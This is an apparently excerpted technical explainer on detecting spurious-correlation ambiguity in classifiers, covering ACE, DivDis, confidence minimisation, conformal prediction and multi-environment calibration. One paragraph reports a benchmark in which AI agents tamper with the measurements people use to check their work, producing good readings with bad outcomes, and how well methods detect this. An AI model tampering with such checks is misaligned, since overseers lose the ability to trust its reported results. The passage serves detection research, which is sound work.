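| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE found the background concept without any background labels. However, the researchers used test labels to match classifiers to concepts for scoring, so the table doesn't show that ACE can tell which classifier learned which concept.

The accuracies in the table also set a minimum for how well disagreement between the two classifiers identifies conflict images. With two classes, the classifiers disagree on conflict images and agree on the rest unless exactly one of them is wrong. With a bound of 50%, the bird classifier is wrong on 7.2% of images and the background classifier on 9.3%, so disagreement must correctly separate conflict images from the rest for at least 83.5% of the test images. The same calculation gives a minimum of 64% for DivDis and only 48% for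 ordinary training, which is no better than guessing.

### From disagreement to low confidence

Averaging turns the disagreement into low confidence. Suppose the mouth classifier gives a smiling face marked SAD a probability of 0.99 for "happy", and the word classifier gives it 0.01. The average is

$$\frac{0.99+0.01}{2}=0.50.$$

On a smiling face marked HAPPY, both classifiers give 0.99, and so does their average. Each classifier is just as confident on the conflict picture, but the averaged confidence completely separates the two pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where the combined prediction is flat wherever their two classifiers disagree.

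Softening the individual classifiers would make the drop smaller. At a temperature of 2, their predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.91 and 0.09. The average on the conflict picture is still 0.50, but the average on the ordinary picture falls to 0.91.

Keeping the separate predictions is more useful than keeping only their average. A face too blurred to read might get 0.5 from both classifiers, so its average would also be 0.5. The two predictions differ by 0 for the blurred face and by 0.98 for the conflict picture, so a reviewer could tell the two problems apart.

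After training, Lee and colleagues ask for labels on the pictures where the classifiers' predictions differ most, then keep the classifier that gets those pictures right. On completely confounded data, DivDis with four such labels did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. A person could also choose a classifier without new labels by looking at heat maps that show which parts of each picture it relies on.

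Daniels and colleagues ran one test that comes close to measuring the AUROC between agreement and conflict inputs. In it, AI agents can tamper with the measurements people use to check their work. Good measurements always mean a good outcome in the trusted data, so the two concepts are completely confounded. On untrusted data, tampering sometimes produces good measurements with a bad outcome. On the Diamond in a Vault benchmark, ACE's AUROC for telling real successes from faked ones was within 0.01 of the best method's 0.985. The best method uses contradictions among several measurements, which ACE does not need. On the Generated Stories benchmark, ACE beat the simple baselines but not the best method.

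### Where disagreement goes wrong

ACE depends on a good lower bound on the share of conflict inputs. On Waterbirds, half of the new images were conflict images, but with a bound of 10%, ACE's gain on the worst group was small compared with the variation in the results. A bound above the true share forces the classifiers to disagree on inputs where the concepts agree.

Daniels and colleagues suggest trying a range of bounds and keeping the highest one that does not make the validation loss much worse. This worked very well on artificial images and moderately well on realistic ones. However, they chose the cut-off for "much worse" knowing the true rates, and they call it ad hoc.

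The classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant. Suppose some of the new HappyFaces pictures were taken outdoors, but none of the training pictures were. Two classifiers could both read the word indoors and give opposite answers outdoors. They would fit every label and disagree confidently, but their disagreement would signal the change of setting rather than a conflict between concepts. This is a serious problem because, as Armstrong points out, simple pictures contain hundreds of usable features, and two classifiers can represent only a small part of the possible disagreement.

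Builders also need inputs on which the relevant concepts differ. If the new pictures are all agreement pictures, any disagreement must come from other features. Builders without suitable pictures could try to make some. Pagliardini and colleagues created extra inputs for their example with points on a plane by altering existing ones to mislead a classifier, and CutMix can sometimes produce conflict pictures by pasting part of one picture onto another.

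### Inputs marked as ones to doubt

A more direct approach is to show a single network which inputs deserve low confidence. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* first trains a network normally and then fine-tunes it with the loss

$$\text{cross-entropy on labelled inputs}+\lambda\times\text{cross-entropy to equal probabilities on doubtful inputs}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is usually 0.5. With two classes, the added term is smallest when the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. This amounts to applying label smoothing at full strength to the doubtful inputs and not at all to the labelled ones. The only thing it needs beyond ordinary label smoothing is a list of the doubtful inputs.

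The list can even include inputs that don't belong on it. Suppose the doubtful set is simply a batch of unlabelled HappyFaces pictures, some of them conflict pictures. An ordinary smiling face marked HAPPY has two opposing influences on it, since the labelled data push its confidence up and the added term pulls it down. If such pictures count equally in both sets, their best confidence at $\lambda=0.5$ is

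$$\frac{1+0.25}{1.5}=0.83.$$

A smiling face marked SAD appears only in the doubtful set, so its best confidence is 0.5. The network would therefore signal the conflict even under complete confounding, and no one would have to pick out the conflicting pictures. Like ACE, the network would still need features that distinguish those pictures from the others.

The method has worked very well on unfamiliar inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers was 0.777 after plain training and 0.749 with label smoothing at a strength of 0.25. Fine-tuning on a mixed batch that included other house numbers raised it to 0.997. Three other sources of unfamiliar images gave the same pattern. A few thousand examples of the right kind can therefore add a lot to what smoothing does, although house numbers are easier to recognise as unfamiliar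 than a new combination of familiar features.

On Waterbirds, the researchers used a different list. They split the training images in half, trained a network on one half, and marked the images it misclassified in the other half as doubtful. They then measured performance on a test set with a much larger share of conflict images.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on the most confident 90% |
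|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 15.1% | 88.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the held-out labels | 85.9% | 15.3% | 89.0% |
| Confidence minimisation | 86.5% | 13.9% | 89.5% |

The gains are small, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same held-out images improves accuracy by much of the same amount. One reason may be that the held-out half has only 120 conflict images. The network was right on about 97% of images with this mixture, which suggests that it marked fewer than 100 as doubtful.

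Marking a model's mistakes, like using input-dependent temperatures, detects errors rather than ambiguity. The held-out half of Waterbirds-100% contains no images where bird and background conflict, so the marked images would be ones the model got wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a blurred bird.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, add a second output that could distinguish conflict from lack of information. Their network gives each class an amount of evidence, $e_k\ge 0$. With two classes, the probability of class $k$ and the overall uncertainty $u$ are

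$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{e_1+e_2+2}, \qquad u=\frac{2}{e_1+e_2+2}.$$

With two classes, evidence of 9 for each gives probabilities of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.1. No evidence for either also gives probabilities of 0.5, but an uncertainty of 1. A smiling face marked SAD should produce strong evidence for both classes, and a blank picture should produce none. But if the mouth and the word are completely confounded in training, the labels don't require the network to collect evidence from both. Ye and colleagues instead use the uncertainty to retrain the network on held-out data, giving mistakes more weight when the uncertainty is high, so that it predicts the labels more accurately on rare groups.

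### Group labels in the calibration data

*Conformal prediction* works without retraining the network. It replaces the single predicted class with a *prediction set*, a list of labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a two-class problem, a set containing both labels indicates uncertainty.

The simplest version scores each label as one minus the probability the network gives it. The user computes this score for the correct label of each image in a calibration set and finds the threshold that 90% of the scores do not exceed. For a new image, the list includes every label whose score is within the threshold. This guarantees that the list contains the right label for about 90% of images overall, but not for about 90% of the images in any particular group.

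Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, measured how unequal the groups can be. They trained simple classifiers on the features of four large image networks, using five training methods. One classifier used ordinary training on features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. With one shared threshold, its lists included the right label for 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of those showing waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the calibration images, so missing the right label for about half of it barely changed the average.

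They then set a separate threshold for each combination of bird and background. Coverage of the worst group rose from 0.509 to 0.854, although the network and its scores stayed the same. This gain of 0.345 was the largest across eight combinations of network and dataset, and the smallest was 0.059. The choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 0.358 with a shared threshold, but by at most 0.024 with separate thresholds.

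The lists can have better coverage without identifying conflict images, as the imaginary classifier that uses only the background shows. With the Waterbirds training mixture as calibration data, the correct labels have these scores.

| Group | Score of the correct label | List with a shared threshold | List with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.016 | landbird | both |
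| Waterbird on land | 0.984 | landbird | both |
| Waterbird on water | 0.148 | waterbird | both |
| Landbird on water | 0.852 | waterbird | both |

The shared threshold is 0.148, which covers 95% of the images but none of the conflict images. Separate thresholds for each group cover every image, but only by listing both labels for every image. The bird in a new picture is unknown, so when the background is land, the method has to test "waterbird" against the lenient threshold for waterbirds on land. A picture of a landbird in a forest passes that test as easily as a picture of a waterbird does.

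The CLIP results show the same pattern. Separate thresholds lengthened the average list for waterbirds on land, the worst group, from 1.08 labels to 1.28. But lists for other images grew too, raising the average over all images from 0.98 to 1.21, so the worst group's lists exceeded the overall average by slightly less than before.

Separate thresholds also require calibration images from every group, labeled with bird and background. Octadion and colleagues found that a second classifier can often supply the background labels. For 30 of 34 combinations of network, dataset and training method, coverage with predicted backgrounds was within 0.02 of coverage with true ones. But the second classifier still had to be trained on recorded backgrounds, and the calibration images still needed bird labels. On Waterbirds-100%, two of the four thresholds could not be set because there would be no conflict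 images.

### Calibration in several environments

Calibration itself can reveal a shortcut if people check it in more than one place. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of a classifier that predicts illness with a probability of 0.9 for some patients. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something whose meaning differs between the hospitals. They therefore ask for one classifier $f$ that is calibrated in every environment $e$ separately:

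$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=p,\;E=e]=p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ and } e.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a patient who is ill and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is the hospital or other source of the data.

Suppose the shape of a digit gives the right label 75% of the time in two equally large environments, while its colour gives the right label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses only colour, with confidence 0.85, is calibrated on the combined data, but its confidence is off by 0.05 within each environment. A classifier that uses only shape, with confidence 0.75, is calibrated in both environments.

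A classifier that uses both shape and colour also fails. When the two conflict, the shape is right 25% of the time in one environment and 43% in the other, so no single confidence can be correct in both. A single temperature can't fix this, because it applies the same correction everywhere. Fitting a separate temperature to each environment could calibrate the colour classifier in both, but would hide the evidence that it relies on colour.

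Wald and colleagues prove that this idea works for linear classifiers on normally distributed data. Suppose $d$ features have an unstable relation to the label. A classifier that is calibrated in more than $2d$ environments must give all $d$ features zero weight, provided the environments differ enough from one another. They almost always do if their properties vary freely.

This is the strongest theoretical case for calibration as a defence against shortcuts. Kina and Petersen point out that a calibrated classifier may need the shortcut, but this applies within a single hospital. If a chest drain changes the probability of a collapsed lung by different amounts in different hospitals, a classifier that uses the drain in the same way everywhere cannot be calibrated in all of them.

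Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks on coloured digits and tested them on data where the link between colour and label was reversed. Networks with lower average ECE within the training environments tended to be more accurate on the reversed data (correlation −0.92). They also fine-tuned networks with a penalty for miscalibration in each environment. On tissue slides from an unseen hospital, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the original networks' accuracy varied widely between runs. On satellite images, it raised accuracy in the worst unseen region from 32.6% to 44.2%.

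Part of the gain on tissue slides came from moving the cut-off between the two classes. Fitting one increasing curve to the combined held-out data, without regard to hospital, already raised accuracy to 71.2%, and such a curve can't reverse the order of any two slides.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and many environments. Ten unstable features would require at least 21 environments, and ordinary photographs may have hundreds of such features. Wald and colleagues regard the theorem as motivation for the method more than a full justification. The method has to reward accuracy as well as calibration, because a classifier that gives every patient the same probability of illness, equal to the overall share who are ill, is calibrated wherever that share is the same.

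If the method succeeded, it would also remove the ambiguity instead of signalling it. A classifier that ignores colour is as confident on a digit in the wrong colour as on one in the right colour. That is desirable if people care about the stable feature. But the method can identify the stable feature only because the two features conflict in some of the training data, at rates that differ between environments. If the mouth and the word agree in every environment, a classifier that uses only the word is calibrated in all of them, however many there are.
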